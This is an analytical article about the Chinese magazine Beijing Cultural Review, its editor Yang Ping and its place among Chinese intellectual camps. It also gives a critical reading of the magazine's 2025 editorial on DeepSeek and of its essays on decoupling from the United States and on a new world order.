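# Beijing Cultural Review (Wenhua Zongheng) and its essays on artificial intelligence

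## What Beijing Cultural Review is and whom it publishes

Beijing Cultural Review (文化纵横, *Wenhua Zongheng*) is a Chinese magazine of politics, culture and social theory. It appears every two months and carries long essays by academics, writers and sometimes its own editors. Yang Ping, a former newspaper journalist, founded it in 2008 and has run it since. Its subjects range from ancient history to village land. In recent years it has also covered artificial intelligence, most visibly in a 2025 editorial on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It is a different publication from *Beijing Review*, the state-run English-language newsmagazine.

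The magazine's foreign partners use its Chinese name in their own edition because it is hard to translate. *Wenhua* means both "culture" and "civilisation". *Zongheng* means "verticals and horizontals" and also alludes to the strategists who helped to unify China some 2,000 years ago through diplomacy and alliances, according to Tricontinental's *Wenhua Zongheng*, the partners' introduction to the magazine.

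### Yang Ping and his magazine

Yang had already edited one influential journal, *Strategy and Management*. Huanqiu's *修远经济与社会研究基金会理事长杨平* (2015), a short profile, traces his career through *Beijing Youth Daily*, *China Youth Daily* and *China Times*. He helped to start the journal and became its first chief editor. The historian David Ownby recounts in Palladium's *Chinese Intellectual Ecology* (2021) that the journal, launched in 1993, was a main venue for a decade of bitter argument among intellectuals, which some now call the "spittle wars". Yang then moved closer to business, as secretary-general of an environmental association that nearly a hundred companies from the mainland, Hong Kong and Taiwan had set up. In 2007 and 2008 he ran the Sun Yefang Foundation, which supports economics.

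Since 2008 he has been both director of the magazine and chief executive of the Beijing Long Way Foundation (修远基金会, Xiuyuan), which funds or conducts economic and social research. It is unclear who pays for the magazine. His two posts make the foundation an obvious candidate, but they do not prove that it subsidizes the magazine.

Yang and Turowski (2021) put the magazine's print run at only 15,000 copies an issue in *Sozialismusdebatte chinesischer Prägung*, a German anthology of ten of its essays. They count 400,000 subscribers on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, and other social media, and report that readers have shared some articles more than three million times. Yang co-edited the book, so these are more or less the magazine's own figures. Even if they are inflated, they suggest that most readers come across individual essays on a phone rather than in a full issue.

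According to the anthology's introduction, by Jan Turowski of the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, a German left-wing foundation with an office in Beijing, more than 1,200 authors wrote for the magazine in about ten years. They include the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Amartya Sen and the historian Perry Anderson. Turowski adds that in 2019 the magazine entered the main Chinese citation index for the social sciences, where it was the only journal without a direct tie to a university or state research institute. That independence is relative, since Yang has a research appointment at the Central Institute of Socialism, which belongs to the eight minor parties that China permits alongside the Communist Party.

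Yang calls the magazine's mission "cultural reconstruction", which means rebuilding shared values in modern China. He discusses the phrase in the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation's video interview *Pursuing Cultural Reconstruction*. Turowski's introduction gives the clearest account of the reasoning, which is that China changed so fast that it ran into crises of modernisation, and the magazine exists to look for ways out of them. His list of its subjects begins with changing values and includes party politics, rural and urban society, technological revolution and new industry. On this view, a new technology is a cultural matter because it changes how people work and live together.

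Ownby mentions in *Yang Ping and the Beijing Cultural Review* (Reading the China Dream, 2024) that Yang has also compared his magazine to *The Atlantic*, the American magazine of politics and ideas. The comparison probably refers to the kind of reader he wants. His editors try to combine scholarship with political relevance and to avoid jargon and very narrow questions. Their own research department plans themes separately from the daily work of publishing. Unlike the editors of *The Atlantic*, they have to work around a list of off-limits subjects.

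### Publishing under censorship

Ownby, who translates Chinese essays for the website Reading the China Dream, presented his 2024 interview with Yang as an illustration of both how much a Chinese editor can do and "the compromises that are required". In Palladium, he writes that the authorities signal which topics are off-limits, including Xinjiang and Tibet, and punish open dissent, but do not tell intellectuals what to say on the subjects that stay open. He concludes that Chinese intellectual debate is both managed and real.

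Cheek (2010) had made the same point in *The “Directed Public” of China’s Public Intellectuals*, comparing the Party's management of public argument to its management of the market under authoritarian capitalism. Both men argue against the idea, common abroad, that a Chinese intellectual must be either a dissident or a mouthpiece, but neither claims that public argument in China is free.

Some of the compromises are visible in print. The German anthology, for example, uses the phrase "unrest of 1989" for the Tiananmen Square protests that the army crushed, and Turowski warns his readers that they will find such wording repellent. Other compromises are omissions, which readers can only guess at, so a missing argument is poor evidence about what the magazine's authors believe.

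Editors who misjudge the limits can lose their magazine. *Yanhuang Chunqiu*, a reform-minded monthly, printed some 200,000 copies, far more than Yang Ping's magazine. A crackdown in 2016 halted it, and it came back under new management. Its deputy chief editors had included the journalist Yang Jisheng. According to the University of Vienna's *Yang Jisheng*, he published books in Hong Kong on the leadership's internal struggles and had to cut and change an earlier book on the censors' orders.

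### The camps of Chinese intellectual life

In the 1980s most Chinese intellectuals were hopeful liberals. After the Tiananmen protests and the fall of the Soviet Union, the leadership tightened political control and sped up market reform, and intellectuals split over the inequality that followed. The divisions that formed in the 1990s still loosely define Chinese intellectual life.

New Left writers criticise market reform and defend a strong state and the socialist legacy. Liberals favour markets, individual rights and limits on state power, though they disagree about how far the market should reach. New Confucians want China to base its political order and morals on the Confucian tradition, and some want Confucianism to be a state religion. Nationalists put China's strength and independence first, and they borrow from Marxism or theories of Chinese civilisation depending on the argument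 they are making.

The balance between these camps shifted after the financial crisis of 2008, which China weathered better than the West. Liberals, who had treated Western institutions as the standard to reach, have been on the defensive since. According to Ownby, the New Left largely gave up its critical stance and embraced the state, partly because the state had reduced poverty and curbed some of the market's excesses. So an essay from the Chinese left in the 2020s may well defend those in power.

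### Four contributors

Yao Yang, an economist at Peking University, fits several of these labels. He has worked with New Left scholars, argued in a Hong Kong journal in 2009 that China would eventually need elections and full civil liberties, and more recently turned to Confucianism. On 2 July 2021, the day after the Communist Party's centenary, Beijing Cultural Review published a long essay by him on its online platform. Ownby translated and introduced the essay in *Yao Yang on Rebuilding China's Political Philosophy*.

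Yao starts with Buddhism, a foreign teaching that China took more than a thousand years to absorb and make Chinese. He argues that China now has to do the same with the West. The Party is itself a product of Western influence, since Marxism came from Europe. Yao still defends its revolution, partly by pointing out that in 1978 China was poorer than India, yet its life expectancy was 12 years higher and its infant mortality half as high. He thinks the Party's lasting mistake was to repudiate Chinese tradition. Deng Xiaoping, the leader who opened the economy after 1978, corrected this in practice by returning to pragmatism and promotion on merit, but the Party never updated its theory to match. Yao wants it rebuilt with Marxist philosophy "as its guide and Confucian politics as its essence".

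The essay repeatedly praises the Party but never mentions Xi Jinping, though it appeared during a campaign to tie the centenary to his name. Ownby doubts that the date was an accident but is unsure whether to call the omission resistance. That caution seems right. Such an omission is deniable, which is presumably why an editor could print the essay.

The sociologist Cao Jinqing proposed a discussion of privatising collectively owned land in an essay looking back on forty years of reform, which dates it to about 2018. Collective ownership in the countryside is among the last large parts of the socialist economy, and Turowski calls the proposal daring and well outside the political mainstream. One would expect such an idea from a liberal economist, but it appeared in a magazine that its German editors present as socialist.

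Wang Hui, the New Left's best-known figure, joined the review *Dushu* ("Reading") in 1996. *Dushu and the Chinese Intelligentsia* describes it as one of the few influential magazines of the 1980s that were still vigorous at that time. His essay for Beijing Cultural Review, from the decade before 2021, deals with "post-party politics" and treats the crisis of political representation as a worldwide problem that China shares with Western democracies.

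Jiang Shigong, also of the New Left, is the most committed defender of the party-state among the four. The magazine published his "Revolution and the Rule of Law: Understanding the Chinese Path" in the same period. His wider position is clearest in a long 2018 essay, in which he tried to rally intellectuals behind Xi Jinping Thought and criticised groups of liberals and New Confucians for straying from it. Yang has published Jiang, who would like to see less pluralism, as well as Yao, who practises it.

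### Left, liberal or open forum

Outsiders have given conflicting descriptions of the magazine's politics. A reviewer for MR Online, a website of the American socialist magazine *Monthly Review*, welcomed its international edition as a chance for the Chinese left to speak for itself. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, called it "an influential platform for Chinese liberal intellectuals" in *Runaway Tech Capital AI vs. Socialist Open-Source AI?*, an issue of ChinAI, his newsletter of translations on Chinese AI. The magazine's foreign partners describe it as a platform for different ideological positions, and Ownby calls it "middle-of-the-road".

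Ding's label, "liberal," has the least support. He offers no examples, and he applied it to the DeepSeek editorial, which places its hopes in collective action under socialism and blames the profit motive for much of what is wrong with AI. Chinese liberals do not usually write like that. None of the liberals Ownby names, such as Xu Jilin and Qin Hui, appears in the German anthology, though one would not expect to find them in a book about socialism. Ding may have used "liberal" loosely to mean intellectuals who are independent of the propaganda system, which would be defensible.

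The label "left-wing" is better supported. Turowski writes in the introduction to the anthology, which has Yang's name on the cover, that the magazine explicitly sees itself as a socialist space for debate. The editors' own pieces also support the label. The anthology includes two, one on "Socialism 3.0" and one on Chinese civilisation and the Communist Party, written for the Party's 96th anniversary in 2017. But the signed essays vary more than the label suggests. Turowski says that they often contradict one another and range from close agreement with official language to open distance from it. Yao's Confucian programme and Cao's land proposal are hard to fit under "the voice of the Chinese left".

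The partners' description fits best if it is amended to say that the magazine is a forum run by socialists. Contributors from several camps can publish there if they take up the questions its editors care about. An unsigned editorial is good evidence of what Yang's circle thinks, while a signed essay gives its author's view and shows only that the editors thought the argument worth printing. The least certain part of this judgement is how open the magazine is to liberals, since there is little evidence that they publish in it.

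### What reaches foreign readers

Most foreigners know the magazine only through translation, and its translators have their own political leanings. The international edition, in English, Spanish and Portuguese, is a joint project with Tricontinental: Institute for Social Research, directed by the Marxist writer Vijay Prashad, and Dongsheng, a group that produces a newsletter on China. The edition's opening editorial, *Towards a Conversation Across Civilisations*, accuses the United States of waging a "New Cold War" on China and Russia. It acknowledges that Chinese thought includes "the ardent advocacy of neoliberalism" but describes only the Marxist and patriotic currents in detail.

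A joint editorial team chooses essays especially important to the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America. The first issue led with Yang's own article on China's historical destiny to stand with the Third World, and later issues covered the campaign against poverty and the country's ecological transition. The team first planned four issues a year, but Tricontinental later gave the number as two. The issue on poverty contained three articles. At that rate the edition can carry only a small part of what appears in six Chinese issues, and a reader who relied on it would have good reason to agree with MR Online. Tricontinental also agreed to write a column for the Chinese edition.

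The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation is just as open about its outlook. In *Building Bridges in Beijing and Beyond*, Balhorn describes its work in China as part of a "longstanding socialist and internationalist commitment". Turowski tried to show the magazine's range by choosing essays at varying distances from the official line, but all ten belong to a debate about socialism. Ownby, by contrast, wants to show that Chinese intellectual life is plural, and an essay that does not mention Xi suits that purpose well.

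The DeepSeek editorial reached English readers through ChinAI, a newsletter whose subscribers vote on what it should translate. The editorial won by the largest margin Ding had seen in almost twenty rounds of voting.

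## Two paths for AI: the 2025 editorial on DeepSeek

In the spring of 2025 the editorial board of Beijing Cultural Review published a commentary on the AI company DeepSeek and its place in the rivalry between China and the United States. Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* gives the title only in English, as a question about how "the West's misjudgment of China's AI ecosystem" has distorted global competition in technology. The editors mention lobbying by OpenAI in March 2025, and the newsletter's podcast feed dates the English version to 14 April, so the original must have come out in March or early April. Marianne Lu, a technology and security policy fellow at the American research institute RAND, translated the commentary. This account relies on her summary and the passages she quotes.

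The editorial argues that monopolistic tech capital, meaning large technology companies and their investors, leads AI in the United States and promotes the story of a contest with China to win export controls and lighter regulation. In the editorial's view, DeepSeek has shown that a company can innovate without that much capital, and its open models bring the benefits to schools, hospitals and factories. The editorial also argues that AI developed for profit erodes work, ethics and social ties, but that collective action under socialism can protect them. The claims about American lobbying and cheap innovation hold up fairly well if they are narrowed, but the step from DeepSeek's example to socialism is the weakest part of the argument.

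### The company and its model

Liang Wenfeng founded the Hangzhou-based company DeepSeek in July 2023. He had made his money with High-Flyer, a hedge fund he started in 2015 that uses machine learning to trade. According to an early profile by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, DeepSeek had taken no outside funding.

On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 competed with OpenAI's reasoning models and was open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run them. Soon afterwards, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion, or 17% of its market value, in a single day. The computer scientist Li Guojie (2025) recounts this loss, a record for an American company, in *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考*, an essay on what DeepSeek means for the course of AI.

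### Tech capital and the story of a race

A few very rich companies do lead American AI. In 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion, according to Oman Observer's *DeepSeek valued at more than $50 bn after funding round*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together held about 63% of the global cloud computing market in the second quarter of 2025, against 8% for Chinese providers, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. "Monopolistic" describes the cloud business better than the model business, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete fiercely to build the best model.

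In a passage that names the investor Peter Thiel, the editors also accuse right-wing capital in Silicon Valley of playing up competition with China to make itself more important, and of using it to push for export controls on China and deregulation at home.

They have good evidence on deregulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's article on the industry's lobbying, goes back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". People then used DeepSeek's success to make the same kind of argument. Wheeler (2025),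 a former chairman of the US communications regulator, predicted eleven days after the R1 release that some people would use it as a reason to drop domestic oversight. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had already argued that R1 proved Trump right to revoke Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

Export controls fit the editors' account much less well. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared. Transformer traces them largely to officials with backgrounds in policy research, some of whom feared that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broadly human abilities, would gain lasting dominance. Much of the industry disagreed. Nvidia called the controls "misguided", and the trade body that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft opposed tighter ones. Sacks, who comes from the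 same circle of investors as Thiel, preferred Chinese AI to run on American chips. Among the big developers, Anthropic was the one that pressed for stricter controls.

The editors therefore treat groups that wanted different things as one. They could fairly reply that all of these groups told the same story about China, and that Anthropic is tech capital too. But that reply supports only the narrower claim that American companies use the rivalry to argue for whatever policy suits them, including opposite policies on chips.

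Jeffrey Ding probably had this kind of thing in mind when he introduced the translation and called some of the editors' comparisons "overly crude". He refers back to an earlier issue, ChinAI #292, on how Chinese thinkers misperceive American technology strategy, and calls the problem a "misperception spiral". He has criticized Americans as well. A later issue, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, takes on a leading American developer. Washington also contributes a good deal to the misreading. Its AI Action Plan, published a few months after the editorial, opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that summer, a Chinese participant complained that this line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

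### How much capital it takes

The editors' most confident claim is that DeepSeek made its breakthrough with "relatively modest resources", which they treat as strong evidence that the amount of capital does not determine innovation. Many readers in early 2025 would have thought of the $5.6 million that the press gave as the cost of DeepSeek's model. *Toward a People's AI*, a critique from the American left published by Truthdig, explains that this figure covered only a small part of the development and that the company's total spending plausibly exceeded $500 million. Liang could afford this because his hedge fund managed about $8 billion.

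Even the corrected figure is small next to the $13 billion that Microsoft alone had put into OpenAI, so a weaker form of the claim still holds. The version in Li's essay is about right. He writes that DeepSeek broke the "superstition" that heavy computing and heavy spending are the only way to develop AI, but he expects developers to keep adding computing power, only more rationally. The Asialink article is harsher, arguing that DeepSeek's debut caused such a shock because people wrongly believed it had escaped the "scaling law", the observed tendency of models to improve with more computing power and data.

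DeepSeek's fundraising since then supports Li, because its founder, Liang, evidently still thinks capital matters. In June 2026 the company raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*. Liang reportedly put in about 20 billion yuan himself, and the internet company Tencent was among the outside investors. By August DeepSeek was seeking more. The Information's *Deepseek* page reported revenue of about $70 million for the first seven months of the year, and a net loss. Sacra, a company-research firm, cites a Crunchbase report that DeepSeek raised a further $15.9 billion in October, which would bring the total to more than $23 billion within five months. Even so, DeepSeek is still worth far less than its American rivals.

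The Chinese state doesn't seem to either. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, lists a reported government plan to spend 2 trillion yuan, nearly $300 billion, on AI computing infrastructure.

Chinese companies are constrained by chips as well as money, because they cannot freely buy the best ones. In July 2026 Chinese media reported on a meeting transcript in which Liang spoke of reliance on Nvidia chips and a persistent Chinese lag behind the United States. Fortune (2026) carried the story but warned that Bloomberg had not verified the online posts about the transcript.

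Washington is also tightening controls on cloud computing services, which let companies rent computing power instead of buying chips, according to *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily. The article argues that Washington can restrict chips and manufacturing equipment but can hardly contain algorithms that developers share openly across the world. Beijing Cultural Review's editors would probably accept this reply. It is true of the algorithms, but training a new model with them still takes chips.

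The distillation dispute raises the possibility that some of the capital behind cheap Chinese models was American. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer benefit from another company's spending. OpenAI publicly accused DeepSeek of distilling its models in late January 2025, before the editorial appeared. By August 2026 the dispute had reached governments, and China Daily ran a headline accusing Washington of blaming China while distilling Chinese models itself. OpenAI's accusation does not establish how much R1 relied on other developers' models, but if it relied on them heavily, "relatively modest resources" leaves out part of the cost. Lu's summary includes no response from the editors on this point.

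Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (December 2025) judged that Chinese models, especially open-weight ones, seemed to have caught up with or even passed their global counterparts. A year later the strongest models are American again, and the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail them by some months. That is remarkable for companies with so much less money. It suggests that a clever team can get close to the leaders for a small fraction of what they spend, but it does not suggest that the team can take the lead or stay close without a lot of capital and computing power.

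### What open models spread, and to whom

The editors credit DeepSeek's open models with bringing affordable AI quickly into education, healthcare and manufacturing. They add that organisations can install the model on their own machines, so they have less need to worry about privacy and data security.

DeepSeek's models are less open than the phrase "open source" suggests. The Open Source Initiative, which sets the usual standard, asks developers to share information about the training data, the code that trains and runs the system, and the model's parameters. All accounts agree that DeepSeek released its parameters and withheld its data. They differ on the code, which Truthdig says the company withheld and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* says it released. DeepSeek probably published the code for running the model but not for training it. So outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly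 matters to a hospital that only wants to run the model on its own server, which is the use the editors have in mind.

It is unclear whether many hospitals do so. Organisations did rush to adopt DeepSeek in early 2025. The Fudan University philosopher Wang Xingfu (2025), in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思*, reported that they were using it in medicine, education, business and government systems, and he credited it with giving the whole population a first education in AI. A few months later, in the ChinAI issue *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, Ding used those three words to describe DeepSeek's adoption in China. He based this on a Chinese trade report, which he translated as *The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*. All-in-one machines are servers that come with the model installed, the kind of local deployment that the editors praise. Those with the full model were selling poorly, and buyers were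 making scattered purchases of cheaper versions instead. In February 2026 The Wire China (2026) still found AI adoption significantly lower in China than in the United States and other major markets.

The privacy claim has a similar weakness. Local installation does keep data in the building, so the reasoning is sound. But Sinocities' *The "Low trust-Open Source" Paradox of AI Adoption in China* draws on a month of conversations with founders, cloud companies and public bodies there, in which distrust over data security repeatedly came up as an obstacle to business use of AI. Open models may have eased that worry for some users, but they have clearly not removed it. Moving quickly also carries risks in a hospital. Thorbecke (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, warned that rushing to deploy the technology without guardrails puts people's health at risk.

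The editors also believe that DeepSeek forced big companies to rethink their strategy of dominating through intellectual property and capital. Truthdig's critique is the most damaging to this claim because it comes from the left. In the 1980s Richard Stallman and his allies began promoting free software as a way for users to control their own computers. Corporations then found they could run free software on their own cloud servers, keep their improvements private and charge for access. Something similar happened to R1 almost at once. Microsoft put it on its Azure cloud, as Li notes with some pride, and Mark Zuckerberg said that DeepSeek would benefit Meta. A free model still needs computers to run on, and the companies that the editors call monopolies own most of the world's cloud servers.

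### From DeepSeek to socialism

In the second half of the editorial, the editors worry that AI will erode labour, ethics and social bonds until people lose touch with the real world. They blame the profit motive, and cite online abuse, echo chambers, the decline of Western democracy and a possible new Luddite movement as signs of where it is leading.

Chen Deli, a researcher at DeepSeek, expects some of the same harm from his own field. According to TechCentral, he said that AI could threaten jobs within five to ten years and take over the rest of human work within ten to twenty. He wanted technology companies to act as a "defender" of society when that happens. If he is right, the danger comes from what the systems can do, and an open model from Hangzhou would displace a clerk as readily as a closed one from San Francisco. The editors might answer that the profit motive determines how fast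 companies replace people and who bears the loss. That is reasonable, but it makes DeepSeek part of the problem that socialism has to solve.

The editors present DeepSeek as part of the solution, but the company is a poor example. It is a private, for-profit business controlled by one man, Liang, and it shares the American companies' goal of building AGI. Liang has spoken of building an ecosystem in which the whole industry uses DeepSeek's technology. DeepSeek's defenders have a case when they point to his motives. In 2023 he said that there was no commercial rationale for the research he wanted to do, and High-Flyer has said that it cares about "long-term social value". ChinaTalk's writers take him at his word, but they also stress how little DeepSeek resembled a state-backed Chinese company, which is the opposite of what the editors need. If DeepSeek behaved well in 2025, it did so because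 of a billionaire's preferences and his young engineers' enthusiasm.

In DeepSeek's 2026 funding round, investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, for at least five years and without voting rights. The only exception was a state-backed AI fund, which reportedly invested about one billion yuan directly in DeepSeek. The arrangement gives workers and users no say either, though one could call it a way of keeping capital from running the company.

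Openness is not obviously socialist. The American company Meta also released open-weight models, while Robin Li, the founder of the Chinese search company Baidu, called open source an "IQ tax" and insisted that closed models would win. Necessity is a simpler explanation for China's preference for open models. Fortune (2026) describes Chinese companies with tighter capital, fewer advanced chips and a smaller domestic profit pool, which turned to open models, low costs and foreign markets in response. The government has also promoted open source for two decades to reduce dependence on foreign software, but it might change its mind. ChinaTalk doubts that the Party would let powerful open models circulate once a single user could do serious damage with them.

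The editors' claim is easier to support if "collective action under socialism" means that the Chinese state will regulate AI more actively than the American one. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* says that China's top officials have made a considerable effort to govern the technology and worry more than American politicians about its social effects. But much of the state's support for AI is ordinary industrial policy. interest.co.nz lists guidelines for better training data and a national computing grid, neither of which protects jobs. In Lu's summary, the editors name no law or institution that would protect them.

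### The contrast with OpenAI

The editors close by writing that OpenAI lobbied the US government in March 2025 to promote "democratic AI" and ban China's "authoritarian AI". But they say it is already clear which country's path tech capital has captured.

The editors describe the lobbying fairly. In its submission to the Trump administration, which was preparing its AI Action Plan, OpenAI argued that American AI "built on democratic principles" should prevail over "autocratic, authoritarian AI" built by the Communist Party. It also proposed that allied countries ban Chinese equipment and models that endanger privacy or security, which is narrower than a ban on all Chinese AI. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including its requests for faster construction of data centres and looser copyright rules on training data. This is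 the best single piece of evidence for the editors' claim that American companies profit from the rivalry.

OpenAI's label could still be true. A 2023 Chinese law requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that harms the nation's image. ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* reports that DeepSeek has refused questions about the Tiananmen crackdown and even about who Xi Jinping is. Lu records no reply from the editors to this charge, and they could hardly have printed a frank one. OpenAI focused on who controls a model politically and the editors on who profits from it, and each chose the issue that makes its own country look better.

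## Other essays on technology, political order and rivalry with the United States

Beijing Cultural Review had published a good deal on the rivalry with the United States before DeepSeek became famous. The first issue of its international edition, *On the Threshold of a New International Order* (2023), consists of three essays on world order. None is about AI, and they deal largely with decoupling, the cutting of economic and technical ties between China and the West. All three authors want China to build a new international system with developing countries. They differ over how much of the old system can remain, and none of them explains well where the new system's advanced technology would come from.

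### Yang Ping on sanctions

Yang Ping's essay, "The Ukraine Crisis and the Building of a New International System", led the magazine's June 2022 issue. Western governments had recently cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network behind most international payments, and frozen the Russian state's foreign reserves. Yang argues that liberal capitalism abandons its rules in a crisis. In his view, freezing the reserves broke principles that liberals call timeless, such as the sanctity of private property. He warns that China could be next and says it should start building a parallel system now.

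He does not want China to leave the existing one. He writes that the home market alone cannot modernise a country of China's size, and that a break with the West would bring back the isolation of the 1960s and 1970s. He would build on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure projects abroad, though he complains that Chinese firms and local governments have used it to make money and neglected strategy. He also proposes a "Development International", a permanent organisation of developing countries, because conferences and declarations are too loose for the task.

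Yang is right that the sanctions showed how exposed a country is when it keeps its reserves in Western currencies. But he writes of the "outbreak" of a crisis and does not discuss the invasion that provoked the sanctions. China's risk of similar sanctions depends partly on its own actions, above all towards Taiwan, which he does not mention.

Yang also underrated technology restrictions. He lists "technology blockades" with trade wars and oil embargoes as typical means of confrontation, much milder than what Russia suffered. Four months later Washington used one of these milder measures against China, imposing broad controls on advanced chips. Yang later took this into account. According to The Wire's *China Should Woo Global South Under BRI to Counter West*, a report from New Delhi, he gave export controls as well as sanctions as a reason to be ready to decouple. Yet his remedy of closer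 ties with developing countries suits financial sanctions much better than chip controls. These countries can offer China oil, minerals, customers and ways to pay without dollars, but few could replace the chips it can no longer buy.

The introduction to translated excerpts from a speech Yang gave at Renmin University in Beijing contrasts him with two other Chinese scholars. Da Wei wants to preserve ties with the West, while Lu Feng calls for self-reliance in technology, which is a more direct answer to a ban on chips.

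### Yao Zhongqiu on industry

Yao Zhongqiu (not the economist Yao Yang) is a professor of international studies at Renmin University. His essay "Five Centuries of Global Transformation" argues that the West dominated the world for closer to 200 years than 500. He attributes this dominance to industry, which gave the West the best ships and cannons. In his view, China's rise as a manufacturer brings the world back to a more balanced state.

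Yao divides China's industrialisation into four stages. After 1949 the Soviet Union supplied a complete basic industrial system. From the 1970s China imported American and European technology, and light industry grew quickly in the towns of the south-east coast. Around 2000 the state began to build infrastructure and steer industry on a large scale, which gave China the world's largest manufacturing sector. In the present stage China is applying information technology to industry, and Yao thinks American fear of being overtaken at this stage has changed relations between the two countries.

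By this account, China relied on foreign technology to get through the first two stages and still needs some. Yao describes a division of labour in which China gets advanced components from Western factories and transfers production capacity to poorer countries, particularly in Africa. Decoupling would cut off the components, and he does not say what would replace them.

Yao expects the United States to keep declining because its financiers earn more abroad than they would from industry at home. For the same reason, he doubts that the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law to revive American chipmaking, can succeed. But American investors have also funded the companies that lead in AI, and the chip controls work because American firms design chips that nobody else can match. A country can evidently lose many of its factories and still keep the few products that others cannot do without. Yao could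 reply that the number of factories would matter more in a long war.

He models the new order on *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of a world held together by moral example. He imagines several regional systems, starting in East Asia, with China as a mediator between them. He thinks a full-scale war is almost impossible because the Pacific is so wide and the United States habitually weighs losses against gains. If China keeps growing stronger and shows it is willing to use its power, he expects the United States to make a rational decision to withdraw from East Asia, as Britain did when it gave up its own position.

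This is the boldest prediction in the issue, and the comparison with Britain does little to support it, because Britain gave way to a friendly power and Yao expects the United States to give way to a rival. He also blames outside powers for the poor relations between China and its neighbours, which overlooks the disputes that Japan and Vietnam have with Beijing themselves.

### Cheng Yawen's three rings

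Cheng Yawen, a political scientist at Shanghai International Studies University who used to teach at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences, is the most pessimistic of the three about the West. In *Building the “New Three Rings”* (2022), his university's English version of his essay, he dates the turmoil and the talk of decoupling to 2018, when China–US relations changed, and thinks the process is unlikely to reverse. Unlike Yang, who believes that China can keep benefiting from the present system while it builds another, Cheng writes that China can no longer develop inside Western-led globalisation. Like Yang, however, he would keep cooperating with the West for as long as the West allows it.

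Cheng divides the world into centre and periphery. States are equal in law, he argues, but a few rich ones make the rules, control the money supply and protect their technological lead through intellectual property rights. They welcomed China's growth until it came close to joining them. Cheng uses Mao Zedong's terms, calling the rich countries the world's "cities" and the rest its "countryside". Mao's forces won the Chinese revolution by surrounding the cities from the countryside, and Cheng wants developing countries to work together in the same spirit.

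Cheng's *Three Rings*, as the newsletter Sinification calls its translation, proposes that China rank its foreign relations in three rings. The first is East Asia, Central Asia and the Middle East, which matter for energy and security. The second is the rest of the developing world. The third is the United States, Europe and other industrialised countries, with which China would trade industrial products, technology and knowledge. The essay went online again in China in 2023, just after Beijing brokered a deal between Saudi Arabia and Iran, both in the first ring.

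Cheng has better figures than the other two. Developing countries produced less than 25% of the world's output in 1980 and 42.2% in 2021. China's trade with Arab states grew from $15.2 billion in 2000 to $244.3 billion in 2018. China now makes nearly 30% of the world's manufactured goods, about the same share as the United States at its peak in 1953.

The figures show that China has other customers, but not that it has other suppliers of advanced technology. Cheng places such suppliers in the outermost ring, which he expects China to lose. In 1953 the United States also led the world in technology and issued its main currency. Cheng recognizes the currency problem and proposes currency swaps and an independent payment system, but he has no comparable plan for technology. His totals for Asian trade also include Japan and South Korea, both American allies. Yao remarks in the same issue of Wenhua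 Zongheng that these two countries "lack real autonomy", so they would offer China little protection from an American embargo.

American technology policy has so far developed much as Cheng expected. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, deputy director of its Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, traces the pressure from the first Trump administration's blacklisting of the telecoms company Huawei through Joe Biden's controls to reports that the second Trump administration had considered banning Chinese models. She argues that all three administrations saw China as their main competitor in AI. Beijing has since done some of the decoupling itself by officially rejecting the weakened chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The three essays present decoupling only as something the West does to China and leave out the possibility that China would choose it.

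The magazine's international issue of December 2025, Wenhua Zongheng (2025), continues the subject with essays on "a World Order without Hegemony" and on the turmoil of Donald Trump's second term. Yang saw Trump's tariff war as further evidence that Washington drops its own rules when they no longer suit it.

### Di Dongsheng's plan to spread Chinese AI

Di Dongsheng, deputy dean of the School of International Studies at Renmin University and a colleague of Yao Zhongqiu there, has applied Mao's image of the cities and the countryside directly to AI. He often meets officials from the planning, foreign and industry ministries. His two 2025 essays on AI first appeared outside Beijing Cultural Review. The first, a speech to a conference on AI in manufacturing, came out on the news site Guancha.cn on 28 April, and the second ran in the September issue of his university's *Overseas Monthly Report*.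 They make a useful comparison because Di writes as a strategist who wants China to win.

In *China's AI Moment*, Di asks whether AI could let China keep its factories. Over 600 years, he says, the centre of world production moved from China to Europe, then to the United States and back to East Asia. Industry usually leaves when wages rise, and since 2012 some has left China for Vietnam and India. But some Chinese factories already run around the clock in the dark, with a few technicians watching from a control room. If labour hardly affects the cost of a product, a manufacturer has less reason to move. Di calls the struggle for industry a zero-sum game and hopes that India will not succeed in taking over Chinese industries.

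Di's proposal is hard to reconcile with the magazine's essays on world order. In Yao's account, China passes factories on to Africa, and Cheng wants the countryside to escape its dependence on the cities. If Di's proposal is carried out, many poor countries will lose the route out of poverty that China took.

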